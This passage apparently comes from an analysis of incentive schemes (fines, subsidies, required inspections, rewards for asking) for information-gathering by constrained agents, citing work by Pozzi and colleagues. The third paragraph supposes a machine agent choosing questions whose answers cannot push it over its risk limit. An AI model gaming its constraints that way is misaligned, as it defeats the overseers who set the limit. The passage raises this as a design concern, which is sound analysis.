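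Pozzi and colleagues also recommend prices, but how much the owner values inspections depends on the form of the price. The fine of seven times the repair cost per failure makes her value them as society does. The 70% repair subsidy reduces all her stakes, so she values an inspection at only 30% of what it is worth to society. In their mixed scheme, with a 30% subsidy, she values it at 70%, so she would still skip some worthwhile inspections unless the regulator paid the difference.

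If failure is penalized instead of limited, someone has to set the penalty using the same losses that would justify the limit. A penalty also doesn't cap the probability of failure, so the agent will accept an even chance of failure if the gain is large enough.

A designer who can't settle on a price could require the agent to ask questions. Pozzi and colleagues point to building codes that make owners collect data. They also consider requiring owners to value each inspection by an official formula and pay for it whenever that value exceeds its cost, though they expect this to be controversial. Such a requirement should be easier to impose on a machine. But an agent that must ask questions and can choose them will prefer ones whose answers can't push it over the limit, so a separate component or a person should choose the questions.

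Rewards for asking are the least promising remedy. The constrained agent in the main example asks about W1 only if the reward exceeds 47.5 points. If every question earned that much, the agent would also ask useless ones, and an agent slightly above the limit already has an incentive to ask too many. Pozzi and colleagues therefore make the reward depend on the owner's current beliefs, so that it covers only the difference between what an inspection is worth to her and what it is worth to society. To calculate that difference, the regulator has to know what a failure costs society, and if it knew that, it could charge the owner for failures instead.
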